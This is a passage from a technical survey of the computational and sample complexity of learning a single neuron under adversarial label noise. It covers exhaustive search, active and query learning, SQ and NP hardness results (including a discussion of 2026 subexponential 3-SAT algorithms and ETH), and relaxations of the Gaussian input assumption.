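About d·log(ω/ν) samples suffice for an exhaustive search over directions when ν is a small constant, so the obstacle is computing time. The hardness also depends on the noise, because Song and colleagues give a polynomial-time algorithm that recovers v up to sign from only d + 1 samples when ν is at most exp(−Õ(d³)). It uses the Lenstra–Lenstra–Lovász lattice algorithm to find how many whole periods each v·x contains, then solves a linear system. In ten dimensions, exp(−d³) is below 10^(−430), so the algorithm effectively requires exact labels.

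### ReLUs that are almost always inactive

A neuron's direction can also be hard to detect when its activation is monotone but flat on nearly all inputs. One example is the ReLU neuron max(0, v·x − b), with ‖v‖ = 1 and bias −b < 0. Its information exponent is 1 for every b, but the degree-1 term becomes negligible as b grows.

| b | Probability of a nonzero output | Mean square | Share at degree 1 | Share at degrees 0 to 5 |
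|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.075 | 33% | 97% |
| 3 | 0.0013 | 2.0·10^(−4) | 0.9% | 72% |
| 5 | 2.9·10^(−7) | 1.9·10^(−8) | 0.0004% | 1.5% |

Guo and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Agnostic Learning of Arbitrary ReLU Activation under Gaussian Marginals*, give a one-dimensional example in which noise can reverse the sign of the correlation E[yx]. The labels equal the ReLU's output when x ≥ 0 and √(2·OPT) when x < 0. The ReLU contributes Φ(−b) to the correlation, and the noise contributes −0.56·√OPT. A tiny error spread over half the inputs adds little squared error but can change the correlation a lot. If OPT is 1% of the ReLU's mean square, the ReLU's contribution is larger at b = 3, but at b = 5 the noise's contribution is 27 times as large as the ReLU's, and the correlation has the wrong sign.

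As in the lower bounds for the exact guarantee, the lower bound for CSQ algorithms uses only the neuron's high-degree part as labels. For a target factor α > 1, the construction sets b so that the ReLU has mean square 3ε, then removes as many of its lowest Hermite terms as possible while keeping the total squared size of the removed terms at most ε/α. The original ReLU then has error at most ε/α, so a learner with the guarantee α·OPT + ε must have error at most 2ε. Predicting 0 has error at least (3 − 1/α)·ε, which is more than 2ε. The learner's output must therefore correlate with the labels, and the counting argument applies.

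With α = 10, this construction removes degrees 0 and 1 at b = 3 and degrees 0 to 5 at b = 5. Guo and Vijayaraghavan show that the number of removed degrees tends to infinity as ε → 0. A calculation with the noise operator shows that this number grows in proportion to b², and hence to log(1/ε). CSQ algorithms then need either a tolerance of d^(−Ω(log(1/ε))) or exponentially many queries. The inverse of this tolerance is polynomial in d for fixed ε, but when ε falls like a power of 1/d, it is superpolynomial for every constant α.

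### One threshold on the labels

Guo and Vijayaraghavan also give an SQ algorithm that reaches O(OPT) + ε for arbitrary bias, in time polynomial in d, 1/ε and the length bound W. It uses existing methods when the bias is moderate and linear regression when the bias is so high that the ReLU is almost always active. For strongly negative biases, it tries a grid of values for b and for the length of the weight vector. After rescaling to length 1, it runs two phases for each pair:

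1. Compute the top eigenvector of E[xxᵀ·1(|y| ≥ 1/b)], where 1(·) is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise.
2. Starting from this vector or its negative, take gradient-like steps that give more weight to inputs far out in the direction of w.

The threshold in phase 1 removes the small errors that mislead gradient descent. In the example with b = 5, the noisy labels are about 0.00002, far below the threshold of 0.2. With the same OPT of about 1.9·10^(−10), an adversary could raise the labels above 0.2 on at most a fraction OPT/0.2² ≈ 5·10^(−9) of inputs where the ReLU is inactive. The ReLU's output exceeds 0.2 on a fraction 10^(−7) of inputs, about 20 times as many. On those inputs (v·x)² is at least 27, while the squared component along any orthogonal direction averages 1. The top eigenvector is therefore close to v or −v.

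Phase 2 multiplies each term by exp(b·(w·x)/2 − b²/8), which in effect moves the center of the Gaussian inputs to (b/2)·w. Phase 2 also keeps only inputs with w·x ≥ 0.995·b. If w has an overlap of at least 0.9 with v, this reduces the noise to an exponentially small fraction of the useful part, and about log(1/ε) steps suffice. The proof fails for starting overlaps below about 0.74.

Only phase 1 goes beyond the CSQ model, because it applies a threshold to y.

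### How this fits with the results for monotone units

A biased ReLU is monotone and 1-Lipschitz, so the constant-factor theorems for monotone activations cover it. This does not contradict the CSQ lower bound, because the algorithms behind those theorems also start by thresholding the labels.

By contrast, every gradient step on the surrogate loss is correlational. The guarantee for these steps depends on the curvature of the loss, which for a biased ReLU is only Φ(−b) at v. At b = 5, the earlier error bound is therefore at least 3.5 million times OPT. The same steps still achieve error within a constant factor of OPT if the bias stays within a fixed range.

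Whether a strong bias matters depends on ε and W. A neuron max(0, w·x − b) with ‖w‖ = W equals W times a ReLU with a unit weight vector and threshold b/W, so an excess error of ε for the neuron corresponds to ε/W² for the rescaled ReLU. If the rescaled ReLU has a mean square below ε/W², predicting 0 is good enough. For ε = 0.01, predicting 0 is good enough at every threshold above 2 when W = 1, but thresholds up to about 4.2 still matter when W = 100. In general, the largest relevant threshold grows like √(log(W²/ε)), so gradient methods have difficulty only when the required error is very small compared with the scale of the weights.

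## How many labels are needed, and what queries save

To see how many labels the learning problem itself requires, we can ignore running time and consider exhaustive search. This method evaluates every weight vector of length at most W on the same n examples and returns the one with the smallest average squared error.

### Exhaustive search

Let L̂(w) be the average squared error on the sample, ŵ its minimizer and v the best weight vector. Then

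L(ŵ) − OPT = [L(ŵ) − L̂(ŵ)] + [L̂(ŵ) − L̂(v)] + [L̂(v) − L(v)].

The middle bracket is at most zero, and the last one averages to zero because v does not depend on the sample. The first bracket is harder to control because the search picked ŵ for its small sample error, so that error is probably lower than the true error of ŵ. A uniform convergence bound controls this bracket by bounding the largest gap L(w) − L̂(w) over all w.

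Suppose that |σ| ≤ B and |y| ≤ B. As a function of t = w·x, the loss (σ(t) − y)² then has slope at most 4BL. A standard symmetrization argument bounds the expected largest gap by twice the ability of the losses to fit random signs s_i = ±1. By Talagrand's contraction lemma, this ability is at most 4BL times that of the linear functions w·x, which is

E[max (1/n)·Σ s_i·(w·x_i)] = W·E‖(1/n)·Σ s_i·x_i‖ ≤ W·√(d/n).

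Altogether,

E[L(ŵ)] ≤ OPT + 8BLW·√(d/n),

so n = 64·(BLW)²·d/ε² examples suffice. For a sigmoid and labels between 0 and 1, the loss has slope at most 1/2, and the excess error is at most W·√(d/n). With d = 100, W = 1 and ε = 0.1, that is 10,000 examples.

If σ is monotone, the number of examples need not depend on L or W. The inputs where σ(w·x) exceeds a threshold form a halfspace, and the VC dimension of halfspaces (the largest number of points that they can label in every possible way) does not depend on the length of w. A bound based on this dimension gives a sample size of order B⁴·d/ε².

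Unbounded labels are a problem when large labels occur at unusual inputs. Take y = e^(x₁²/4)/√(1 + x₁²), which is about 3 at x₁ = 3 and about 100 at x₁ = 5. Its mean square is only 1.25, but y·x₁ has infinite variance, so a few examples can dominate the fit. Clipping the labels to [−M, M] fixes this. M = B is enough for a constant-factor guarantee, because clipping to the range of the activation never moves a label away from any neuron's output. The exact guarantee needs a larger M, about B·E[y²]/ε, because clipping can change the difference in error between two neurons by up to B·E[y²]/M.

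### Coin flips that hide a direction

A learner that must return a neuron cannot improve on d/ε² in general, even for the ReLU. Let v be a hidden unit vector, and let the label be 1 with probability 1/2 + (δ/2)·sign(v·x) and 0 otherwise. A ReLU whose weight vector points along the unit vector u has, at its best length, squared error

1/2 − (1 + δ·(u·v))²/(4π).

With δ = 4πε, an excess error of at most ε implies u·v ≥ 1/2. The learner must therefore find v to within 60°, which takes a number of bits proportional to d. Changing v shifts the bias of each label by only δ/2, so each label gives order δ² bits of information about v. The number of labels n must then be at least of order d/ε². Choosing the inputs doesn't help, because the labels are equally uninformative at every input.

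In the sparse-parity example, an improper learner can beat every ReLU by always predicting 1/2. Improper learners also need fewer examples in general. One such learner gives a weight to each of N neurons in a fine grid and multiplies that weight by exp(−loss/(8B²)) after every example. It predicts with the weighted average of the neurons, and at the end it outputs the average of all n predictors it used. The expected excess error is at most 8B²·ln(N)/n, plus the error from the grid. Since ln N is of order d·log(1/ε) for fixed B, L and W, about d/ε examples suffice for the exact guarantee, up to a logarithmic factor. Averaging helps because the average of two very different neurons with nearly equal errors has a smaller error than either, so the learner doesn't need to determine which is better.

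### Fewer examples when OPT is small

Proper learners also get by with about d/ε examples if a constant-factor guarantee is enough. *Optimistic Rates for Learning with a Smooth Loss* (2010) bounds the excess error of the sample minimizer, up to logarithmic factors, by

H·R² + √(H·OPT)·R,

where H bounds the second derivative of the loss (2 for the squared error) and R is the class's ability to fit random signs, here of order LW·√(d/n). The second term is at most a multiple of OPT plus a multiple of R². An error of C·OPT + ε therefore requires R² of order ε, which means (LW)²·d/ε examples. The price of the exact guarantee also depends on OPT: the same bound gives roughly d·OPT/ε² + d/ε.

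For Gaussian inputs, Zhou, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *Uniform Convergence with Square-Root Lipschitz Loss*, obtain a version with sharp constants. They use the fact that the square root of the loss, |σ(t) − y|, is L-Lipschitz in t. Up to a factor that approaches 1 as n grows, their theorem gives

L(w) ≤ (√L̂(w) + L·‖w‖·√(d/n))² for every w.

With L = ‖w‖ = 1, d = 100 and n = 10,000, the second term in the bracket is 0.1. A neuron with sample error 0.04 then has true error at most about 0.09, and one that fits the sample perfectly has true error at most about 0.01. The theorem requires a moment condition on the loss. It also assumes that y depends only on a few directions of x and on independent noise, so it does not cover an adversary who uses all d directions to choose the labels.

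Some activations need d/ε examples even without label noise. A ReLU with a strongly negative bias outputs 0 on all but a fraction p of inputs, and a learner needs about d nonzero labels to determine d weights, so it needs about d/p examples. The smallest p that still matters is of order ε, up to logarithms. For a ReLU without bias, half the labels are nonzero, so the d·polylog(1/ε) examples that the gradient methods use are close to the minimum of about d.

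For constant-factor guarantees and a known monotone activation, efficient algorithms need at most about 1/ε times as many examples as exhaustive search. The gap is much larger for the exact guarantee. For a ReLU at d = 100 and ε = 0.01, exhaustive search can find a good neuron from on the order of 10⁶ examples, while polynomial regression has to estimate around 10⁴³ coefficients. Lower bounds show that no statistical query algorithm can close this gap.

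### Choosing which inputs to label

Inputs are often easy to obtain but hard to label. In scientific computing, for example, one label may require numerically solving a differential equation. An active learner starts with n unlabeled inputs and chooses which labels to query.

Gajjar, Hegde and Musco (2022), in *Active Learning for Single Neuron Models with Lipschitz Non-Linearities*, borrow a method from linear regression. If X is the matrix whose rows are the inputs, the leverage score of x_i is

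τ_i = x_iᵀ(XᵀX)^(−1)x_i = max over w of (w·x_i)²/Σ_j (w·x_j)².

A score near 1 means that some w produces a large sum at x_i and almost nothing at the other inputs, so the learner can't afford to miss that label. The scores add up to at most d. The algorithm has three steps:

1. Compute all n scores, which requires no labels.
2. Draw inputs with probability proportional to their scores and query their labels.
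3. Fit w to these labels, weighting each squared error by the inverse of its sampling probability and limiting or penalizing the average of (w·x_i)².

Without the limit in step 3, w could grow very long wherever the activation is flat, with no effect on the sampled errors.

Let A be the average of (v·x_i)² over all n inputs. The 2022 analysis needs order d²·log(1/ε)/ε⁴ labels to reach an average squared error of C·(OPT + ε·L²·A). Gajjar, Tai and colleagues (2024) reduce this to Õ(d·L⁴/ε²) labels for an error of C·OPT + ε·A in *Agnostic Active Learning of Single Index Models with Linear Sample Complexity*. They also show that an unknown Lipschitz activation raises the number of labels by only a factor of log² n.

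*Near-optimal Active Regression of Single-Index Models* (Li and Tai, 2025) replaces the constant C by 1 + ε for a known activation, still with about d/ε² labels. The proof works in rounds. A bound on the fitted sums w·x_i limits the sampling error, and a smaller sampling error gives a better bound on those sums. About log log(1/ε) rounds are enough. *Active Regression for Single-Index Models with Unknown Link Functions* (In, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends the result to unknown Lipschitz activations, with further factors of log n. None of the four papers bounds the running time of step 3, which is a nonconvex problem.

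For a learner that returns a weight vector, d/ε² labels is optimal up to logarithmic factors. Li and Tai's hard example in one dimension uses many pairs of inputs, 1 and −1, and an activation with σ(6) = 3 and σ(−6) = 2. The labels of each pair are (3, 2) or (2, 3), depending on the flip of a coin with bias ε. To choose between w = 6 and w = −6, the learner has to detect the bias, which takes 1/ε² labels. Placing an independent copy of the example on each of d coordinates multiplies this number by d. Linear regression needs only about d/ε labels, so the nonlinearity increases the number needed by a factor of 1/ε.

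Gajjar, Hegde and Musco show that the term with A can't be dropped. Their example uses as inputs all 2^d vertices of a cube, each with an extra coordinate equal to 1. For every vertex there is a ReLU that outputs 1 at that vertex and 0 at the others. If OPT = 0, a purely relative guarantee requires a perfect fit, and distinguishing such a ReLU from the zero function takes about 2^d labels.

The number of labels saved by leverage score sampling depends on how uneven the inputs are. If d inputs are the standard basis vectors and all the others are zero, the basis vectors have score 1, but a learner that samples uniformly will almost never see them. Gajjar, Hegde and Musco tested leverage score sampling by fitting a ReLU of a degree-9 polynomial in two parameters to predict the maximum displacement of a damped oscillator. Over a wide range of label counts, it gave almost ten times less error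 than uniform sampling.

Sampling by leverage score gains little when the inputs are Gaussian. For large n, the score of x_i is close to ‖x_i‖²/n, and in 100 dimensions ‖x_i‖² averages 100 with a standard deviation of 14, so the sampling is nearly uniform.

### Derivatives from nearby queries

Under Gaussian inputs, a learner gains much more if it can ask for the label of any point it likes, including points that are not in the data. It can then place many queries around one point x and see how the label responds. Let z be Gaussian and query the points ρx + √(1 − ρ²)·z. The average answer is the smoothed label T_ρy(x), and differentiating the Gaussian density gives

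∇T_ρy(x) = (ρ/√(1 − ρ²))·E[y(ρx + √(1 − ρ²)·z)·z].

To estimate the gradient, the learner multiplies each query's answer by its displacement z and averages the products. For y(x) = a·x, the formula gives ρa, which is the correct gradient of T_ρ y. It doesn't require y to be smooth, because T_ρ smooths y.

Random examples can't provide this local information in high dimension. When d = 100, the nearest of a million random inputs is typically at a distance of about 10 from x, which is about as far as x is from the origin. With √(1 − ρ²) = 0.1, the queried points are at a distance of about 1 from x.

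*Agnostically Learning Multi-index Models with Queries* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2024) builds an agnostic learner from these gradients. Smoothing the labels hardly affects how neurons compare, even though it can greatly change an erratic label function. For a unit vector w, E[σ(w·x)·T_ρy(x)] = E[T_ρσ(w·x)·y(x)], and T_ρσ is close to σ, so a neuron's correlation with the labels changes by at most BL·√(1 − ρ). When B and L are constants, taking 1 − ρ of order ε² is enough.

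The learner next estimates the matrix E[∇T_ρy(x)·∇T_ρy(x)ᵀ] and keeps the space U spanned by its eigenvectors with eigenvalues above a threshold η. The proper learner based on polynomial regression does the same with its fitted polynomial, but that fit takes time d^O(K), and queries make it unnecessary. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the squared length of the gradient is at most B²/(1 − ρ²), so at most B²/((1 − ρ²)·η) eigenvalues exceed η. With both 1 − ρ and η of order ε², the dimension of U is at most of order 1/ε⁴, regardless of d. The learner then runs polynomial regression inside U, or searches U for a good neuron.

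The query learner runs in time poly(d)·2^(poly(1/ε)), compared with d^(poly(1/ε)) for learning from random examples. For the ReLU, a proper version of the learner uses poly(d/ε) labels. If ε shrinks like a small enough power of 1/log d, the query learner still runs in polynomial time, while the lower bounds for random examples are superpolynomial. The result also covers unknown Lipschitz activations, monotone or not. In moderate dimension, queries may save nothing, because at ε = 0.1 the bound on the dimension of the subspace U is 10,000 even with all constants set to 1.

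The Gaussian assumption matters here because queries may not help without it. Vitaly Feldman proved in 2008 that when an agnostic learner of yes-or-no functions must work for every input distribution, whatever it can learn efficiently with queries it can also learn efficiently from random examples.

### Is the exponential in 1/ε necessary?

For proper learners, Diakonikolas and colleagues relate the question to maximizing polynomials. If the labels consist only of degree-4 Hermite terms, the correlation E[y·max(0, v·x)] is a polynomial in v with every term of degree 4, and we can obtain any such polynomial by choosing the labels. Finding the best ReLU then amounts to maximizing this polynomial over the unit sphere, which would not be easy even with a complete description of the label function.

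A fast algorithm for approximating the maximum, even up to a constant factor, would solve the small-set expansion problem. The problem is to distinguish graphs in which some small set of vertices has almost all its edges inside the set from graphs in which every small set has almost all its edges leaving it. If no polynomial-time algorithm solves this problem, then no proper query learner for the ReLU runs in time polynomial in both d and 1/ε.

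This does not show that the exponential is necessary, because the reduction works with ε below d^(−4) and would be consistent with a running time such as poly(d)·(1/ε)^(log(1/ε)). It also does not apply to improper learners, whose output need not determine the maximum of the polynomial.

### Staying where the ReLU is active

For constant-factor guarantees, the running time is already polynomial without queries, and queries reduce the number of labels. The reduction is largest for a ReLU max(0, v·x − b) with large b. This function is nonzero on only a fraction p of inputs, so a passive learner needs about d/p examples. A learner with queries needs about 1/p attempts to find one nonzero label and can then look for the others nearby.

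Diakonikolas, Kane and Ma (2026), in *Robust Regression of General ReLUs with Queries*, make this idea work with adversarial labels. Their algorithm has error O(OPT) + ε, runs in polynomial time and uses

d·polylog(W²/ε) + Õ(min{1/p, W²/ε})

queries. At d = 100 and b = 3, p is 0.00135. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the query learner needs about 840 labels and the passive learner about 74,000.

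Like the passive algorithms for monotone activations, the algorithm gets its starting vector w from a halfspace learner, but this one uses queries. The angle between w and v is at most of order 1/b. The algorithm then improves w by gradient steps, drawing query points from the Gaussian restricted to w·x > b, where the current neuron is active. Because w is close to v, the best neuron is also active at a good share of these points. The restriction makes the useful part of the gradient about 1/p times as large. The individual terms remain small because the ReLU is 1-Lipschitz and the two neurons' outputs can differ by at most |w·x − v·x|. About d queries per step are therefore enough, up to logarithmic factors. The length of the weight vector and the bias are also unknown, and the algorithm updates them separately from the direction so that their errors don't dominate the gradient.

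The algorithm produces several candidate neurons and has to pick one. Testing them on random inputs would take about 1/ε² labels. Queries offer a cheaper test. To compare candidates h₁ and h₂, draw x with probability proportional to the Gaussian density times (h₁(x) − h₂(x))², and average

(y − (h₁(x) + h₂(x))/2)/(h₁(x) − h₂(x)).

This ratio is 1/2 where the label equals h₁(x) and −1/2 where it equals h₂(x). Its average is positive exactly when h₁ has the smaller squared error. If one candidate is much worse than the other, the ratio has bounded variance, so a few queries are enough to identify the better candidate.

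The 1/p term in the query count is nearly unavoidable when there is even a tiny amount of noise. Without noise, a learner could query a point very far from the origin and its mirror image, and one of the two would almost certainly have a nonzero label. But Gaussian inputs almost never land that far out, so an adversary can set all those labels to 0 with hardly any effect on OPT. The learner must then search the region where inputs are common. Diakonikolas, Kane and Ma prove a lower bound of about 1/p^(1 − o(1)) + d queries, even when OPT is far smaller than p.

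They also show that the learner must be free to make up its own inputs. An active learner that can only choose which inputs to label from a pool of m random ones needs at least about d/(p·log m) labels, even without noise. Inputs in such a pool are nearly orthogonal, so finding one nonzero label barely helps the learner find the next. The pool would have to be larger than any polynomial in d for the active learner to need nearly as few labels as the query learner.

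## What the Gaussian assumption does and how far it can be relaxed

The algorithms described so far use four properties of the standard Gaussian:

- It looks the same in every direction. A neuron along v is therefore as easy to approximate by polynomials as one along the first axis, and the average of σ(w·x)·x points along w.
- Its orthonormal polynomials are known, and the noise operator multiplies each of them by a constant.
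- Large values of w·x are rare, so clipping costs little and a learner can estimate averages of high-degree polynomials from data.
- Every direction has variance 1, and every interval of values of w·x has positive probability. This keeps the surrogate loss curved and lets a halfspace learner find the boundary.

Replacing the Gaussian with a larger family of distributions that includes it cannot make any guarantee, including the exact one, easier to achieve. How much harder it becomes depends on the guarantee.

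### Arbitrary inputs

If the inputs can have any distribution, efficient statistical query (SQ) algorithms cannot achieve even a constant-factor guarantee. Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues (2022) prove this in *Hardness of Learning a Single Neuron with Adversarial Label Noise* for every non-constant activation with a finite limit on at least one side, including the sigmoid, ReLU, tanh and Swish. For any constant C, an SQ algorithm with error C·OPT + ε needs superpolynomially many queries or a tolerance smaller than any inverse polynomial. The bound also applies to improper learners.

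The proof starts from a parity of k hidden positions among m random signs, which SQ algorithms can detect only with m^Ω(k) queries or a tolerance of m^(−Ω(k)). It turns the parity into a neuron in three steps:

1. Take k of order log m. The parity depends only on the sum of the k hidden signs, and this sum rarely exceeds order k^(3/4) in absolute value. Replace the parity by a constant outside that range.
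2. Find a polynomial p of degree O(k^(3/4)) in the sum such that σ(p) is always close to one of two values, depending on the truncated parity. One value is the limit of σ on its flat side, so p can be as large as it likes in that direction outside the range.
3. Give the learner every monomial of the m signs up to this degree as a separate input coordinate. The polynomial p is now a weighted sum of the inputs, and σ(p) is a neuron.

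The new input dimension is d = m^O(k^(3/4)), so the original difficulty m^Ω(k) equals d^Ω(k^(1/4)), which is superpolynomial because k grows with m. The neuron's squared error tends to zero, but if the labels are coin flips between the two values, no predictor has squared error below a quarter of the squared gap between those values, which is 0.25 for a ReLU with values 0 and 1. A learner with a constant-factor guarantee could therefore distinguish the two cases.

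Here the best neuron predicts the labels almost exactly, yet no efficient SQ algorithm finds a predictor much better than a constant. In the hard examples with Gaussian inputs, even the best neuron barely improves on a constant. The inputs here are also very different from Gaussian, since m signs determine all d coordinates.

*SQ Lower Bounds for Learning Single Neurons with Massart Noise* (2022) shows that the problem remains hard even when the expected squared noise is bounded at every x. For activations that approach their limit fast enough, efficient SQ algorithms cannot get the error below 1/poly(log d), even when OPT is as small as exp(−Ω((log d)^(8/9))).

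To cover all polynomial-time algorithms, Diakonikolas and colleagues assume that random XOR formulas are hard to refute. Such a formula has m unknown signs and a list of clauses, each of which specifies the product of k of the signs, some of them negated. In a random formula, coin flips determine the specified products. The task is to distinguish random formulas from those in which some assignment satisfies at least a fraction 1 − η of the clauses.

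The assumption is that, for some constants b > 0 and η < 1/2 and every large enough k, no polynomial-time algorithm succeeds with about m^(b·√k·log k) clauses. The best known efficient algorithm needs about m^(k/2) clauses. At k = 10,000 and b = 1, the two exponents are about 920 and 5,000. The noise η is necessary because Gaussian elimination solves the noiseless problem.

An average-case assumption of this kind is hard to avoid. Applebaum and others showed in 2008 that an ordinary NP-hardness proof for improper learning would imply that the polynomial hierarchy collapses, which most complexity theorists consider very unlikely.

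### Fitting a ReLU and the Exponential Time Hypothesis

There are NP-hardness proofs for proper learners. *Tight Hardness Results for Training Depth-2 ReLU Networks* (Goel, Klivans and colleagues, 2020) shows that fitting one ReLU to n given examples is NP-hard, even if the learner only has to come within a factor (nd)^(1/poly(log log(nd))) of the smallest squared error. This factor exceeds any constant once n and d are large enough.

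The same paper also gives an algorithm for the case where the inputs and the weight vector have length at most 1 and the labels lie in [−1, 1]. For any such set of inputs, it gets within an additive error ε in time 2^O(1/ε²)·poly(n, d), which is polynomial in d for fixed ε. This does not contradict the hardness result for arbitrary inputs, because the construction in that result needs weighted sums whose size grows with d.

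Two lower bounds indicated that these running times were close to optimal:

- For one ReLU, no algorithm takes time 2^o(1/ε²)·poly(n, d), if a hypothesis about dense subgraphs holds.
- For a sum or difference of two or more ReLUs that fits the data perfectly, no algorithm takes time 2^o(1/ε)·poly(n, d), if the Gap Exponential Time Hypothesis holds. A single ReLU that fits perfectly is easy to find by linear programming.

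3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true or false to m variables satisfies every clause in a list, where each clause contains three variables. The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) is the conjecture that, for some c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time at least 2^(cm). The gap version is the conjecture that exponential time is needed even to distinguish satisfiable formulas from those in which every assignment violates at least a fixed fraction of the clauses.

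Both hypotheses are false. In October 2026, OpenAI published an algorithm that solves 3-SAT in time 2^O(m·log log m/√(log m)), up to a factor polynomial in the formula's size. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents another subexponential algorithm, which an internal Claude model found independently. Researchers have formalized subexponential bounds from both in the proof checker Lean. An exact algorithm for 3-SAT also solves the gap problem, so the lower bound for two or more ReLUs is no longer supported.

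The bound for one ReLU has also lost its support, although the hypothesis behind it is not stated in terms of 3-SAT. In the dense subgraph problem, the goal is to choose a given number r of vertices from a graph with N vertices so that there are as many edges as possible between them. The hypothesis is that approximating this maximum number of edges within any constant factor takes time exponential in N, even if every vertex has a bounded number of neighbors.

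A 3-SAT formula can express the exact problem with one variable per vertex, one per edge, and some more for circuits that count the chosen vertices and edges. The graph has at most order N edges, and counting N bits takes order N gates, so the whole formula has order N variables. The new algorithms then solve the problem in time 2^o(N), which contradicts the hypothesis.

Lance Fortnow points out in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, that the consequences of a failed hypothesis may still be true. The new results don't give a faster algorithm for ReLU fitting, because the reductions turn formulas and graphs into ReLU problems, not the reverse. Weaker versions of the bounds would also hold under a weaker assumption. OpenAI's bound is larger than 2^(m^c) for every c < 1. If the gap problem requires that much time, then fitting two ReLUs takes more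 than 2^((1/ε)^c) time for every c < 1, because the reduction produces instances with ε of order 1/m.

This has no practical effect. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the version of OpenAI's algorithm that attains the stated bound is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses.

The new algorithms do not affect the NP-hardness of fitting one ReLU, which requires only P ≠ NP. They do not affect the XOR assumption either, because it rules out polynomial time and they are only slightly faster than exponential. The best methods for refuting random XOR formulas have also not come near the clause counts in the assumption. In August 2026, *An Approximate Cauchy-Schwarz Inequality and Improved Bounds for Sherali-Adams Refutation* proved that a linear programming method works for odd k with m^(k/2 + δ) clauses, and it described spectral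 methods as the state of the art.

OpenAI's bound is also consistent with the lattice assumption behind the hardness result for Gaussian inputs. The assumption rules out running times of 2^O(d^β) with β < 1, and OpenAI's bound exceeds all of these even for a formula with only d variables.

### Enough mass where the neuron is active

Constant-factor learners need much weaker assumptions than Gaussian inputs. Early ones worked for log-concave distributions, whose density has a concave logarithm. This family includes the Gaussian and the uniform distribution on any convex body. Wang and colleagues note that these learners required light tails in every direction, not too much probability in any narrow interval, and a density bounded below near the origin. The last requirement excludes all discrete data.

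Their own learner, which takes gradient steps on the surrogate loss, replaces these requirements by two conditions. The first is a margin condition on one best weight vector v, which we scale to length 1. For some constants γ, λ > 0,

E[xxᵀ·1(v·x ≥ γ)] has smallest eigenvalue at least λ.

Inputs on which the best neuron is clearly active must therefore vary in every direction. The second condition limits the tails by requiring Pr[|u·x| ≥ r] to be O(r^(−5)) for every unit vector u.

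The proof of sharpness uses each condition. For an input with v·x ≥ γ and an activation with slope at least β on the positive side, the product (σ(w·x) − σ(v·x))·(w·x − v·x) is at least β·(w·x − v·x)² when w·x is positive. When w·x is negative, it is at least βγ·|w·x − v·x|. This second bound grows only linearly with the difference, but the tail condition makes large differences rare.

For the ReLU and constant W, the learner reaches error C·OPT + ε with d·polylog(1/ε) samples if the tails decay exponentially. If the tails decay like r^(−k) with k > 4, it needs about d·(1/ε)^(2/(k−4)) samples, which is d/ε² at k = 5, d/ε at k = 6 and d/√ε at k = 8. The running time remains O(nd). Wang and colleagues also adapt the method to GELU and Swish.

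The two conditions allow some discrete inputs, such as the uniform distribution on {−1, 0, 1}^d. The margin condition can fail for the uniform distribution on {−1, 1}^d. For example, if v points along (1, 1) in two dimensions, the only input with v·x > 0 is (1, 1), so the matrix has a zero eigenvalue in the direction (1, −1).

The price of generality is a larger constant C. If Pr[|u·x| ≥ r] ≤ e^(−r/B) for r ≥ 1, the general argument gives a sharpness of

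μ = γλβ/(6B·log(20B/λ²)),

which Cao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron*, also use. For a ReLU with Gaussian inputs, the best choice of γ makes this about 0.006, whereas the direct calculation gives 1/2. In the error bound (8·(L/μ)² + 2)·OPT, the constant would rise from 34 to more than 200,000.

The learners for arbitrary monotone activations depend more heavily on the Gaussian assumption. They add noise to x without changing its distribution, and they use the independence of w·x from the component of x orthogonal to w. Neither step works for a general log-concave distribution.

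### Polynomial approximation without a known basis

Polynomial regression by least squares needs neither rotational symmetry nor a known basis. If every weighted sum w·x has light tails, one degree K works for all weight vectors, but how large K must be still has to be determined.

Tails matter because powers of t magnify them. The average of t^20 is about 6.5·10^8 for a standard Gaussian, but about 2.4·10^15 for a two-sided exponential distribution with the same variance. The theorem behind *Constructive Approximation under Carleman's Condition, with Applications to Smoothed Analysis* is that polynomials can approximate any function with finite mean square if

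Σ (1/E[t^(2k)])^(1/(2k)) = ∞.

The terms of the sum shrink like 1/√k for the Gaussian and like 1/k for exponential tails, so the sum diverges in both cases. For a density proportional to e^(−√|t|), the terms shrink like 1/k², so the sum converges and the condition fails.

Koehler and Wu turn this into bounds on the degree using Fourier transforms. If p is the best polynomial of degree K, the residual σ − p is uncorrelated with 1, t, …, t^K. The Fourier transform of the residual times the input density therefore vanishes to order K + 1 at frequency zero and remains tiny at low frequencies. A smooth σ has little weight at high frequencies, so the approximation error is small. Let R(Ω) be the total weight of σ's Fourier transform beyond frequency Ω. The root-mean-square error is, up to constants, at most

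- e^(−cK·log K) + R(Ω) if the tails are strictly lighter than exponential, in the sense that E[e^(at)] is finite for every a and grows at a limited rate, provided K is at least a certain polynomial in Ω;
- tanh(cΩ)^K + R(Ω) if the tails are merely exponential.

For the sigmoid, R(Ω) decays like e^(−πΩ), so Ω of order log(1/ε) is enough. The degree is then polynomial in log(1/ε) if the input distribution has tails lighter than exponential. If the tails are exponential, tanh(cΩ) is so close to 1 that the degree must grow like a power of 1/ε. For the ReLU, R(Ω) decays only like 1/Ω, so Ω must be of order 1/ε.

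| Tails of w·x | Degree for the sigmoid | Degree for the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | log²(1/ε) | ε^(−4/3) |
| Strictly lighter than exponential | polylog(1/ε) | poly(1/ε) |
| Exponential | poly(1/ε) | exp(O(1/ε)), up to a log factor |

Substituting R(Ω) into the bounds with ‖w‖ = 1 gives the last two rows. Smoothness helps under all three kinds of tails, but a sigmoid with exponential-tailed inputs needs a degree similar in form to that of a ReLU with Gaussian inputs. Regression takes time d^O(K), so moving from Gaussian to exponential tails substantially increases the runtime even for an analytic activation.

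### Competing with a blurred target

Another way to relax the problem is to weaken the benchmark. In smoothed agnostic learning, the learner competes with the best function after small random perturbations of its input. For yes-or-no labels and noise level τ, the benchmark is

OPT_τ = min over f of Pr[f(x + τz) ≠ y], with z an independent standard Gaussian.

At τ = 0, the smoothed benchmark is the usual agnostic benchmark. If x is Gaussian and the labels match a halfspace through the origin exactly, the perturbed halfspace misclassifies an input with probability arctan(τ)/π, which is 3.2% at τ = 0.1. The smoothed benchmark is close to the usual one when few inputs lie near the boundary.

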